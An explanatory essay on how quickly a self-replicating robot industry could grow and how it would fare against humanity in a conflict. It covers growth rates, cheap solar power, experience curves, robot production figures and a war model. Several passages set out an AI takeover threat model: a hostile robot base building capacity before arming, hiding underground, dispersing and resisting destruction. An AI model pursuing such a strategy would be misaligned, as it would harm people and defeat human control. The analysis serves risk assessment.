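In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder recalculates the von Neumann growth rate for an economy that adapts its methods to cheap robot labour. He starts with 2017 methods, machines that run around the clock, and robot crews that build as fast as today's best builders and don't wait for permits. These assumptions give a growth rate of 0.68 a year.

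Binder is most confident about removing whatever exists only for human workers, such as offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments. The other changes are less certain. AI managers could bring average factories closer to the best ones, which get about 50% more output from the same inputs. Factories could also use simpler machinery and more labour, since he estimates that robots and computing would do a person's job for about 8% of the present wage.

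It would also make sense to build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. An economy that doubles every year grows about a billionfold in 30 years, so a machine built to last that long would spend most of its life producing a negligible share of total output.

American input-output tables going back to 1947 provide some evidence for this approach. If labour were free, the economy of 1947 could have grown more than twice as fast as today's, because manufacturers have since replaced workers with machinery. In Binder's illustration, a 1947 steel mill needs fifty workers where a 2017 mill needs five, but the older mill needs less machinery per tonne of steel. He finds 97 industries whose products are similar enough to compare over time, and lets each use the best method from any of five years between 1947 and 2017.

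The last column below shows when a robot industry that starts at 1% of human output would overtake a tenfold surge.

| Production methods | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time (months) | Flow crossover (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods, fast construction | 0.68 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Nothing built for human workers | 0.88 | 9.5 | 7.8 |
| Also better management, cheaper machines and more labour | 1.28–1.41 | 5.9–6.5 | 4.9–5.4 |
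| Nothing built for human workers, with older methods for the most comparable goods | 1.12 | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| Older methods for all comparable goods, better management and cheaper machines | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–4.9 | 3.8–4.1 |

Binder's central range for the growth rate is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. He thinks known methods could not produce much faster growth.

The upper half of that range depends partly on weak evidence. Binder asked the AI model Claude how much cheaper each type of equipment could be, and acknowledges that no measurements support its answers. The estimates of how readily factories swap machinery for labour are based on small changes in wages, but he applies them to a fall of more than 90%.

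Older methods would also be awkward for a small industry to use. In the model, a factory that uses 1972 methods needs construction and business services that also use 1972 methods, and the fastest-growing economy splits most of its production among methods from four different years. A base with 1% of human output would have to run several partial economies at once, each producing less than 1%.

### Cheaper solar power

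An industry cannot keep doubling faster than its energy supply does. The *energy payback time* of a solar panel is the time the panel takes to generate as much energy as was used to build it. If the payback time is ten days and all the energy goes into making more panels, the supply can grow by at most about 10% a day, doubling in about a week.

Today's solar panels are much slower. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power*, also by Binder, gives solar power a payback time of 1.6 years, so it could double every 13 months at best. Ignoring construction lags, an automated economy running entirely on such panels could double only every 17 months, compared with 7 months on the present mix of fuels. Binder's estimate of four to eight months therefore assumes a supply of oil and gas, which a robot base at war might not have.

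He then designs a solar power system for fast growth. The panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots would unroll and staple to the ground. Its light-absorbing layers of perovskite crystals are half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The panel has to last one year, compared with about twenty-five for ordinary panels. Batteries that store energy in iron would supply power at night.

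With batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, this system takes about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to build it. Once Binder includes the energy needed to build the factories and the time they take to start production, the supply could double every 16 days. The doubling times for his other versions, with shorter power lines or no batteries, range from 9 to 23 days.

No one makes perovskite panels of this kind on a large scale. The batteries also need a catalyst that works for a year, but it has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. AI models helped with the design and estimated the size of the factories, so engineers need to check the figures.

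Even if the design works, it removes only one obstacle. Binder calculates that free energy would raise the growth rate of today's industries from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, shortening the doubling time from 7 months to 5.5. Machine tools and steel would then limit growth. He expects mines and smelters could speed up too, but is less sure about robots, vehicles and computer chips, because they have long supply chains. Cheap solar power could thus allow a base without oil or gas to double in months, but doubling in weeks would require similar improvements in every other essential industry.

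### Learning from experience

Manufacturers usually get better at making a product as they make more of it. An *experience curve* shows how much the cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. The price of solar panels, for example, has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of installed capacity, according to Scientific American's *AI’s Power Needs Will Destroy the Renewable Energy Revolution*. At that rate, the price halves about every three doublings.

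If robots and their factories cost half as much to make, the same industry could make twice as many, and its growth rate would double. In Forethought's note, Davidson and Hadshar expect costs to halve after the stock of robots has doubled one to five times. They had no reliable data on robots, so they mainly used figures for other industries from Nagy and colleagues (2013) and Bloom and colleagues (2020).

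| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips | 0.2 |
| Robots | 1 |

The figure for robots comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which did not publish its raw data. The figures for agriculture, computer chips and the whole economy are based on doublings of cumulative research spending instead of production. Using them for robots assumes that cumulative research spending on robots doubles whenever the number of robots does.

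Suppose the doubling time halves every three doublings, as the figure for the whole economy implies. Each doubling then takes 21% less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, the tenth takes six weeks, and all ten take 4.4 years instead of 10.

More generally, if the doubling time starts at d and halves every k doublings, the flow crossover comes at

t = d × (1 − (s/M)^(1/k)) / (1 − 2^(−1/k)).

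The next table gives the result for a robot industry that starts at 1% of human output. All times are multiples of the initial doubling time.

| Doublings before the growth rate doubles (k) | Crossover without a surge | Crossover with a tenfold surge | Delay from the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 1.1 |
| No learning | 6.6 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

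Learning reduces the value of a surge because the extra doublings that robots need to catch up come last, when they are fastest. If the first doubling takes a year, a tenfold surge delays the crossover by 40 months without learning, but by only seven months if the doubling time halves every three doublings. With the same surge and learning, starting the robots at 0.1% instead of 1% would delay the crossover by only three more months.

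These results assume that the curve continues for all ten doublings. It cannot continue forever, because with k = 3 the formula implies infinite output after 4.8 initial doubling times. Davidson and Hadshar extrapolate much further, to 100 trillion humanoid robots, the number they estimate could run on 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth. By then, the doubling time has fallen to a few days on conservative assumptions and to less than a second on aggressive ones. The second figure is absurd, which shows how unreliable such a long extrapolation is.

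Even ten doublings of cumulative production may be too many for established products. Experience curves depend on everything ever produced. Suppose people have already made thirty times as much steel as they now make in a year. A robot steel industry that started at 1% of present output and doubled its output yearly would make only about fourteen years' worth of steel at the present rate in its first ten doublings, so cumulative production would not double. People have made so few humanoid robots that cumulative production of them could double many times quickly. Davidson and Hadshar warn that growth could stall if some other kind of equipment improved more slowly than the robots.

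The doubling time might also fall more slowly than costs, because the cost of a factory can halve while its construction time stays the same. But AI engineers might learn more from each doubling than people do, or improve the designs through research before building anything.

A more cautious assumption is that learning stops shortening the doubling time once it reaches four months, the lower end of Binder's range. If the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves every three doublings until then, the robots overtake a tenfold surge after about five years, and the surge delays them by 13 months.

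### Designs for self-copying factories

Engineers have also tried to design a self-replicating factory from scratch. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) presents a plan that a NASA study team drew up in the summer of 1980. A rocket would land a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon, where robots would unpack it and dig up soil. A chemical plant would extract metals and other materials from the soil, and other machines would make them into parts and assemble the parts under a roof of solar cells.

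The team assumed that a 100-ton seed could produce its own weight in machinery in a year, then estimated how much equipment this would take. They arrived at 63 to 146 tons, which was consistent with the seed's weight. But if 63 tons of equipment can make 100 tons a year, it can reproduce its own weight in under eight months, while 146 tons would need almost a year and a half. Freitas and Gilbreath call the numbers crude estimates and the design a proof of principle.

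These are also working years, each of which equals two calendar years in the study's growth table, presumably because the Moon's surface is dark half the time. The seed would therefore take about two calendar years to make its own weight in new machinery.

The study claims that the factory could produce about as much as all human industry after 18 working years. That output depends on how quickly new machines join the work. In its table, output by then is 13 million tons a year if each seed builds a complete copy alone, and 3.7 billion tons if all the machines work together on one copy at a time, so that each copy is finished sooner and can help build the next. The second method amounts to doubling every 8.3 working months instead of every 12.

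Engineers use the term *closure* for the degree to which a factory can make everything it needs. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space concluded that 90–96% closure was possible, with Earth supplying the rest as "vitamin parts" such as ball bearings and electronics. These imports would have to grow as fast as the factory. If a 100-ton seed factory needed 5 tons of imported parts to copy itself, a factory a thousand times larger would need 5,000 tons to double.

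In 1980, the NASA team aimed for 100% closure of materials, parts and energy, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004). The seed included a 7-ton plant for making computer chips, which were far simpler then than those a robot industry would need today.

Freitas and Zachary (1981) calculated how much lunar soil such a factory would have to process. Extracting over 90% of the materials it needs would take 2 to 14 tons of soil for each ton of product. Extracting all of them would take 45 tons for the NASA design, which uses only 18 chemical elements, and almost 3,000 tons for a factory that uses the 84 elements found in American industry. A self-sufficient base would therefore benefit from simple machines made of common materials. They also note that no one knows how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

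A later proposal does not need full closure at the start. According to Fabbaloo's *3D Printing the Key to the Solar System* (2016), the industry would begin with simple equipment that cannot copy itself, and each generation would build something more advanced until the industry could make everything. This would make the first shipment easier to design, but the industry would depend on supplies from Earth until then. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017), a rough estimate of the mass and time needed before a lunar industry could sustain itself, finds that most of the missing technology is in robotics and 3D printing.

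Nobody has built any of these factories. When Freitas and Zachary wrote, inventors had made only simple devices that could copy themselves in highly specialised surroundings. They report that the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc was about to open a plant where robots would make other robots, with 100 people supervising. Such a plant automates one stage of production but still buys materials and parts from the rest of the economy.

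### Flies and rats

Living things copy themselves much faster than any of these designs. Davidson and Hadshar point out that at 29°C a fruit fly grows from egg to adult in a week and can then lay up to 100 eggs a day, so a population with unlimited food could double about once a day. Rats can double in about six weeks. Some bacteria double in hours, but Davidson and Hadshar prefer animals with brains as a comparison, because machines that rebuild an economy would need to respond to their surroundings. They conclude that robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

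Some animal populations can double within months, so physics allows complex, mobile machines with their own control systems to multiply that fast. Engineers might achieve faster doubling, since evolution favours survival as well as rapid growth.

However, a fly feeds on fruit and yeast, which already contain the sugars and proteins it needs. In this respect it resembles a machine von Neumann imagined, which copies itself from a large supply of finished parts. Freitas and Gilbreath object that such a machine starts with complicated parts already made. A robot industry has to make its parts from ore, using energy it generates itself.

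Algae are a closer comparison because they grow from sunlight, water and simple chemicals. Binder notes that the fastest-growing algae double every couple of hours. But algae cannot generate electricity, carry energy over long distances or form large, stable structures.

Small size also helps living things grow quickly. Small organisms have a lot of surface for their weight, so they absorb materials fast, and their cells all grow at once at moderate temperatures. Steelmaking, however, requires intense heat, and a small furnace loses a larger share of its heat than a large one.

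Rats also make only more rats, whereas an industry has to make mines, power lines and computers. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that tiny machines could multiply like insects and then switch to building larger ones. That would require technology that does not yet exist, so the speed of animal reproduction is poor evidence about an industry of steelworks and robot factories. If an industry starting at 1% of human output did double every six weeks, it would overtake human output in ten and a half months even if a surge were raising human output tenfold over three years, which is only six weeks later than if human output stayed constant.

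## What present robot production shows

No self-replicating robot industry exists to measure, so the closest data are counts of the robots that people build in ordinary factories. Denain and Rivière estimated the world's output of five kinds of robot in 2025 and how quickly output of each kind had grown since 2022.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | Research and marketing |
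| Quadrupeds (four-legged) | 81,000 | 10 months | Inspection, security and surveillance |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years | Electronics and car factories |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | Various, with a recent surge in military use |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months | Mostly vacuum cleaners |

If the robot industry starts at 1% and the surge is tenfold, these doubling times would put the flow crossover between 5 years (humanoids) and about 80 years (robotic arms) away. None of them is the doubling time of an industry that makes everything it uses, and the shortest is the least reliable.

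### Counts for 2026

Humanoid sales have kept growing at close to the same rate. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly 300% more than a year earlier. Makers shipped another 16,000 in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000. That would be 3.4 times the firm's 2025 figure of 16,000 (Robotics and Automation News, 2026), or a doubling about every seven months.

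Other counts differ a good deal. For 2025, the research firm Omdia counted just over 13,000 humanoids, according to Fortune (2026), while IDC (2026) counted more than 18,000. For the first half of 2026, WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives a worldwide total of 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global. A Chinese industry alliance claims that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026).

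Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a humanoid. The market leader, AgiBot, includes robots with a human-shaped upper body on wheels, while its rival Unitree says only robots with legs should count, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). Few humanoids are as big as a worker. The Chinese maker UBTech sold 1,079 humanoids taller than 160 cm in 2025 and says no other company delivered even 1,000, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026). AgiBot's total, which includes smaller and wheeled models, had reached 20,000 by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

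Most of these machines do not work in factories. Counterpoint's figures in El Diario Web show that 34% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, 27% into research and collecting training data for other robots, and 19% into guiding visitors. Manufacturing took 13%, or about 2,800 robots, and logistics 5%. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%, possibly because it counts robots that greet shop customers as commercial. Theme parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year.

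Production of the industrial robots that do most automated factory work is growing much more slowly. Factories installed more than 600,000 of them in 2025, 11% more than in 2024, which brought the number in use to five million, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The federation forecasts that installations will grow from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7% a year. At that rate, they would double every ten years.

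### Why sales growth is not self-replication

A firm that sells 1,000 robots one year and 2,000 the next has usually hired more people, bought twice as many motors and found more floor space. These resources come from the rest of the economy, and the first 1,000 robots contribute almost nothing to making the next 2,000. The firm's growth rate therefore depends on demand and investment. A self-replicating industry has to supply its own motors, buildings and workers, so its growth rate depends on how much machinery it takes to make more machinery. Humanoid sales could double every six months for years without providing any evidence of how much machinery that is.

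Rapid growth is also easier from a tiny base. Doubling production from 16,000 humanoids a year takes parts for another 16,000, which suppliers can find without much trouble, while doubling it from 16 million takes a thousand times as many. Denain and Rivière add that people now buy humanoids mainly for research or publicity, and that this demand is a poor guide to demand for robots that can do useful work. Extending the present trend to 2031 gives 75 million humanoids a year, which they consider much more speculative than their projections for other robots. They trust the quadruped trend more because buyers already use quadrupeds for practical jobs.

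The growth in humanoid robot production is still weak evidence that production could rise quickly. Output has grown faster than it did for many products at a similar stage, and makers have so far invested little in automated production lines. The history of robotic arms is less encouraging. Manufacturers were making them in large numbers in the 1990s, but output then stayed level until growing Chinese factories began to buy them in the 2010s.

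### How far robots build robots

A better sign of approaching self-replication would be a steady fall in the human labour needed to make each robot, counted from the mine to the finished machine. People still do most factory work. In 2024 there were 177 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, according to The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived* (2026). General Motors tried to build a factory without workers in the 1980s, but its robots could not tell car models apart or fit bumpers properly, and the company eventually closed the factory.

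Robots help make automation equipment. At two Siemens factories in Bavaria, robotic arms weld, cut, assemble and inspect products while workers supervise them from computers. The factory in Amberg makes controllers for other machines. Its output has grown to about 20 times its 1989 level, a little over four doublings in 37 years, with roughly the same number of workers. The plant still needs those workers, and Siemens buys many of its robotic arms from another company.

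Humanoids do far less. AgiBot's G series robots load machines and assemble parts at companies including Longcheer and Joyson, according to IT之家. Counterpoint still describes humanoid use in factories and warehouses as a proof of concept and expects more noticeable growth there in the first half of 2027.

### The delay before new factories open

Even a company with capable robots to sell and unlimited money would have to wait for new factories. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory would take 6 to 9 months in China at best, and more typically 10 to 12. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, so converting a car plant, which takes 6 to 10 months, is often quicker. Ford took 8 to 10 months to switch its Louisville plant to electric cars.

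Making 10 million humanoids a year would take fairly few factories, about 20 the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take some 40,000 people, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000. This estimate is based on a factory of the American firm Agility Robotics that makes at most 500 humanoids a year. The firm aims to make 10,000 a year there, and Denain and Rivière assume it will reach 6,000. They count only the plants that assemble robots, and suppliers would also need more workers and factories.

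If a robot industry cannot grow at all until its first new plants open, the crossover comes later by the full length of the wait. With a start-up delay of L years, the flow crossover comes at

t = L + d × log₂(M/s).

For a 1% start and a tenfold surge, the table gives the result in years.

| Start-up delay | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 9 months | 5.7 | 10.7 |
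| 2 years | 7.0 | 12.0 |

If the robot industry doubles yearly, a two-year delay spans two doublings, so it helps humanity as much as a surge four times as high would. If the industry doubles every six months, the delay helps as much as a surge sixteen times as high. Humanity also keeps making weapons during the delay. In the six-month case, the delay moves the stock crossover from 6.3 years to 8.6.

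The industry waits out a start-up delay only once, whereas a construction lag slows every doubling.

### The supply of gears

Most robot parts are plentiful. A million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1% of the cameras the world now makes. The scarcest parts are precision *reducers*, sets of gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement a joint needs. Denain and Rivière assume that each humanoid uses six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody used them for anything else.

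That limit is about 30 times the output of 2025. At the pace of 2026, humanoid makers would reach it in about two years. They would reach it sooner if they built more dexterous robots. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and hands that complex could triple the number of reducers a robot needs. Past 500,000 humanoids, a third type of reducer would run short next, the compact strain wave gears used in wrists and fingers. The present supply would be enough for about a million humanoids. The supplies of torque sensors and of the encoders that measure a joint's position would each be enough for about 1.25 million.

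The limit will rise, because reducers are much easier to make than computer chips and do not require clean rooms. Present expansion plans would roughly double output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030. Denain and Rivière think output could plausibly increase 10- to 30-fold if demand surged.

They use these limits to estimate how many humanoids the world could make if robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They consider an output of 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable three years later and 5 to 10 million plausible, but think anything above 15 million would take unusual luck. Extrapolating from earlier demand shocks alone gave them 10 to 30 million, so accounting for factory delays and gears lowers the estimate considerably. Market researchers do not assume such a breakthrough, and their forecasts for 2030 are much lower, at 510,000 humanoids from IDC and about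 half a million from Smart Analytics Global.

All these estimates assume that people run the factories. Denain and Rivière expect robots to speed up production after the first few waves by helping to build more robots, but they leave that effect out.

### Forecasts that start from car factories

Some forecasters expect much larger numbers because they assume that car makers would switch to robots, as they switched to tanks and aircraft in the Second World War. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd estimates robot output by weight. The world builds about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg in total. If half of that capacity could go into 80 kg robots, car factories could make about 840 million a year, which he rounds to a billion. He thinks this could take under five years. He expects enough demand because he thinks a robot that could replace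 a worker would eventually cost less than a dollar an hour to run.

Shulman also estimated a billion humanoids a year, based on the mass of machinery that car factories make. But mass is a poor measure of how hard something is to make. Each humanoid needs six planetary reducers, so a billion a year would require 6 billion reducers, 2,000 times what the world makes now. Car factories could provide buildings, presses and trained workers, but reducer production would still have to double about eleven times.

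Todd expects growth to slow once the existing plants are in use, because companies would then have to build new ones. He calculates that without any conversion, production would take 17 years to grow from 10,000 robots a year to a billion if it doubled every year. He guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than past expansions.

A reply to Todd's post uses wartime aircraft production instead. The writer recalls that output of combat aircraft rose about tenfold in one to two years early in the war and then roughly doubled each year. The writer concludes that people could raise output of humanoids from 10,000 a year to a billion a year in five years, and guesses that with superintelligent AI in charge it would take about one year. The five-year estimate requires tenfold growth every year, which the wartime record does not support. Tenfold growth in each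 of the first two years followed by yearly doubling would take 12 years, and growth at the 2.8-fold yearly rate of American fighter production would take 11.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) also assumes very fast conversion. In one of its endings, a fictional AI company starts buying a tenth of America's car factories in February 2028. Those factories make about 100,000 cars a month, and in the scenario they are converted to make the same number of robots. By mid-year, the projected output of new robots of all kinds, including self-driving vehicles and assembly machines, is a million a month.

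This conversion is about five times faster than the wartime ones, because superintelligent AI systems direct each worker and track every delivery. A fivefold speed-up would cut the 6 to 10 months that a car plant takes now to five to nine weeks. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the fivefold figure a reasonable guess and say they are very uncertain. They support it with a remark by Nvidia's chief executive that Elon Musk built a huge data centre in about a tenth of the usual time. However, a data centre consists largely of equipment that other firms have already made, whereas building 100,000 humanoids a month would use more than twice the present supply of reducers. The AI systems would have to design robots that need fewer reducers or expand the supply as well.

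In the scenario's other ending, the robot economy would double about once a year if cut off from the human economy, but it grows faster because it can trade. One argument for yearly doubling is that Tesla's Shanghai factory probably weighs less than a million tons and makes 1.5 million tons of cars a year. But the factory makes cars rather than factories, and it buys its steel, batteries and electricity. To reproduce itself, it would also have to reproduce the mines, steelworks and power plants that supply it.

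The self-driving taxi company Waymo is a slower precedent. In the debate with Cotra, Lee points out that Waymo more or less has working technology but will need years to grow to the point where most taxis have no driver, partly because it takes time to build factories and get permits.

### Who holds the factories

Converting a car plant to make robots or weapons raises output only once, so further growth requires new plants. Converting the world's car plants raises humanity's surge ceiling if humanity does it, or the robot industry's starting share if that industry controls the plants.

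Controlling even a small part of existing industry would therefore help the robot industry catch up much sooner. Suppose humanity makes 100 weapons a year, the robot industry makes 1, and convertible plants could make another 900. If humanity holds all the plants, it can make 1,000 a year, and the robot industry needs ten doublings to match it. If the robot industry holds a tenth of the plants, it can make 91 a year to humanity's 910, and it needs 3.3 doublings. With yearly doubling, its annual output would match humanity's more than six years sooner.

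In *AI 2027*, factory owners sell their plants because they expect large profits, and the government supports the purchase. An AI system that turned hostile after such a sale would start with far more than 1% of human output, but only if robots could do the work in those plants or people kept doing it.

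## What changes when the two sides fight

The crossover formulas assume that neither side attacks the other, cuts off its supplies or copies its machines. They also assume that making weapons doesn't slow the robot industry's growth. A war would break all of these assumptions, and some of the changes could move the crossover further than any plausible surge would.

### Weapons or factories

Because output spent on weapons does not compound, a robot industry facing a long war does best to build capacity first and weapons later. The best time to switch depends on when it needs the weapons. Suppose it wants as many as possible by a set date, D, and let s be its starting share if it made nothing but weapons. If it switches entirely to weapons at time t, it ends up with a stockpile of

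s × 2^(t/d) × (D − t).

A side makes the most weapons by a given date if it switches from building capacity to making weapons 1/ln(2), or about 1.44, doubling times before that date. For an industry that doubles yearly, that is about 17 months. At that point, another month of building would add about 6% to capacity but use up one of the 17 months left for making weapons, which is also about 6%. Before then, another month of building increases the number of weapons the side can make by the date.

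An industry that starts at 1% of humanity's pre-surge output and doubles yearly would therefore spend its first 8.6 years only expanding itself. By year ten it would have made weapons equal to 5.4 years of humanity's pre-surge output. If it had split its output evenly between weapons and growth from the start, it would have made only a seventh as many.

The industry would have almost no weapons for most of the time it takes to catch up. If it doubles every six months and humanity manages a tenfold surge over three years, it could match humanity's stockpile after a little over seven years. But it would make no weapons until about 6.4 years in, when humanity would already have a stockpile equal to 46 years of humanity's starting output. Arming earlier would not solve this problem. By year five, when its capacity reaches humanity's peak, the industry could have at most 2.7 years' worth of weapons,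 while humanity would have 32.

A small guard force would slow growth only a little. Putting a tenth of output into weapons throughout would lengthen the doubling time from six months to about 6.7. But by year five, this would give the industry only 0.4 years' worth of weapons.

The calculation also assumes that the industry knows when the war will start. Harrison writes that in the 1930s Germany could choose when to attack, so it bought weapons for immediate campaigns. Its opponents did not know when or where the attack would come, so they planned for a longer war and built arms factories as well as arms. If humanity chose when to fight, the robot industry would have to arm too early or risk having no weapons when the attack came.

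### Destroying factories as they are built

An opponent can also slow the industry by destroying part of it. To hold it level, the share the opponent has to destroy each month is

1 − 2^(−1/d),

with d in months. This comes to about 11% of the industry a month if it doubles every six months and 5.6% if it doubles every twelve. These are net losses, after any repairs.

Smaller losses still slow the industry down. If attacks alone would halve the industry in a time b, the flow crossover comes at

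t = log₂(M/s) / (1/d − 1/b).

The table gives the result in years for a 1% start and a tenfold surge.

| Share of the industry destroyed each month | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 10 |
| 2% | 6.0 | 15 |
| 5% | 9.0 | 89 |
| 10% | 57 | never |

Destroying 5% of the slower robot industry each month delays it by almost eighty years, because the losses cancel nearly all of its growth. A tenfold surge in wartime production delays it by 40 months. Weapons that can reach the robots' factories are therefore worth far more than the same weapons in storage.

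But destroying 5% of an industry takes more weapons as the industry grows. Suppose a year's worth of humanity's pre-surge weapons output can destroy factories able to make a tenth as many weapons per year. Destroying a base at its starting size of 1% would then take about five weeks' worth of that output. If the base doubled every six months, destroying it after three years would take 6.4 years' worth, about half of what humanity would have stockpiled. After four years, it would take 25.6 years' worth, more than humanity would have.

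Continuous attacks have a similar deadline. If r is the share of capacity destroyed per unit of weapons (a tenth in this example), the largest industry that humanity can hold level is

1.44 × d × r × M,

measured as a multiple of humanity's starting output. With a tenfold surge and six-month doubling, the limit is 0.72, and the robot industry passes it after 3.1 years. Doubling humanity's weapons output would move the deadline by only six months. The value of r is invented, but making the weapons ten times as effective would add only 20 months.

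Humanity's lead is therefore most useful early on, when people could destroy the whole base with a small part of their arsenal. To do so, they would have to find the base, recognise the danger in time and survive the response.

Any part of the base that stays hidden keeps growing. Destroying a fraction f of the industry once delays the crossover by d × log₂(1/(1 − f)), where d is the doubling time. Destroying half therefore delays it by one doubling time, and destroying nine-tenths delays it by 3.3, the same as a tenfold surge. The formula holds only if the surviving industry can still make everything it needs. Destroying the only bearing factory, for example, could do more damage than the factory's share of the industry suggests.

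*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* suggests that an AI would build underground for secrecy and protection, which would rule out solar power. It also argues that the infrastructure would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy, which would be difficult to hide. A smaller starting base would be easier to hide but would take longer to catch up with human output. Starting at 0.01% of that output instead of 1% would require 6.6 more doublings.

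Spreading the industry over many sites would protect it from a single attack, although small plants tend to be less efficient. The industry could also move. The Soviet Union saved much of its specialised arms industry in 1941 by evacuating factories from the path of the German army. Harrison writes that people at lower levels carried out much of the evacuation without permission from Moscow, so disrupting the leadership did not stop it. But a robot base with 1% of human output would have much less territory to retreat into.

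Delay would harm humanity more than in the earlier calculations, where starting a surge a year or two late mainly reduced the stockpile. If the robot industry doubles every six months, recognising the threat a year late quadruples the amount humanity has to destroy.

The industry could also retaliate. Suppose that, after repairs, its attacks reduced humanity's productive capacity by 2% a month. If the industry suffered no losses and doubled yearly, it would overtake a tenfold surge after about 7.4 years instead of 10. Fear of retaliation might also stop governments from attacking while the industry was still small.

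A blockade can stop an industry's growth without destroying anything. If a fixed outside supply X has to cover a fraction q of the industry's needs, the industry's output stops growing at X/q. For example, an industry that has to buy 5% of what it uses, and can get supplies worth only 0.5% of humanity's starting output, stops at 10% of that output. Starting from 1%, it reaches this limit after 3.3 doublings. Denain and Rivière's limit on humanoid production, set by the supply of reducers, works the same way, and a thirtyfold increase leaves room for just under five doublings. Doubling X or halving q allows only one more doubling, so to keep growing, the industry has to learn to make the missing goods itself.

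### Growth on both sides

Humanity could also automate its factories. If all of its industry doubles every h, the flow crossover comes at

t = log₂(1/s) / (1/d − 1/h).

If h is no longer than d, the robots never catch up. If humanity first completes a surge, M replaces the 1 in the numerator. The table gives the crossover in years for a robot industry that starts at 1%.

| Human doubling time (h) | d = 6 months, no surge | d = 6 months, tenfold surge | d = 12 months, no surge | d = 12 months, tenfold surge |
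|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 3.3 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| 36 months | 4.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| 24 months | 4.4 | 6.6 | 13.3 | 19.9 |
| 18 months | 5.0 | 7.5 | 19.9 | 29.9 |
| 12 months | 6.6 | 10.0 | never | never |

Against an industry that doubles yearly, human growth with a doubling time of three years helps humanity as much as a tenfold surge. However, humanity also has to feed and house people. If both sides had the same machines but humanity reinvested only half its output, by Binder's figures its industry would double every 20 months, while the hostile industry would double every 12. Without a surge, the robots would catch up after 16.6 years.

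The formula also assumes that all human industry grows at this rate. Humanity would more likely start with a small automated sector alongside an ordinary economy that had stopped growing. Suppose this sector starts at the same size as the hostile industry and also doubles yearly, but begins two years later. It would always produce a quarter as much as the hostile industry, and the robots would overtake a tenfold surge after 10.4 years instead of 10. To help much, the sector would have to start large as well as grow fast. If it started two years late but ten times as large, the robots would never catch up.

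Growth that speeds up with size would favour humanity more. Forethought argues that if a country's growth depends on its own output, and countries neither trade nor copy each other, the larger country grows faster and its lead widens. By the same reasoning, a human side with equally good machines and 99% of the world's industry should outgrow a hostile side with 1%.

The main objection in Forethought's essay is that laggards copy technology. It would be hard, for example, to stop a rival from obtaining a robot and taking it apart. In a war with a robot industry, humanity might be the side that needs to copy, and captured machines would help. A commenter on the essay replies that leaks would fall sharply if only AI systems in a data centre knew the important secrets, since no human spy could join them. The commenter thinks even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow the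 world, unless the world attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. The essay sets military intervention aside, but in a conflict, military action might decide whether the smaller side gets the chance to grow.

### Using AI to direct people

Until robots can do all physical work, AI could help people do more of it. In Forethought's note, Davidson and Hadshar estimate a tenfold gain, based partly on existing differences between workers. American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, and the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. This help could spread quickly because it needs better AI but no new machines.

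On top of a tenfold surge, a war economy would get a further gain of about sixfold, not the full tenfold that Davidson and Hadshar estimate. Their estimate includes a doubling from office workers moving into manual jobs, and a surge already moves workers into war production. The sixfold gain would delay the crossover by 2.6 doubling times, or 31 months if the robot industry doubled yearly.

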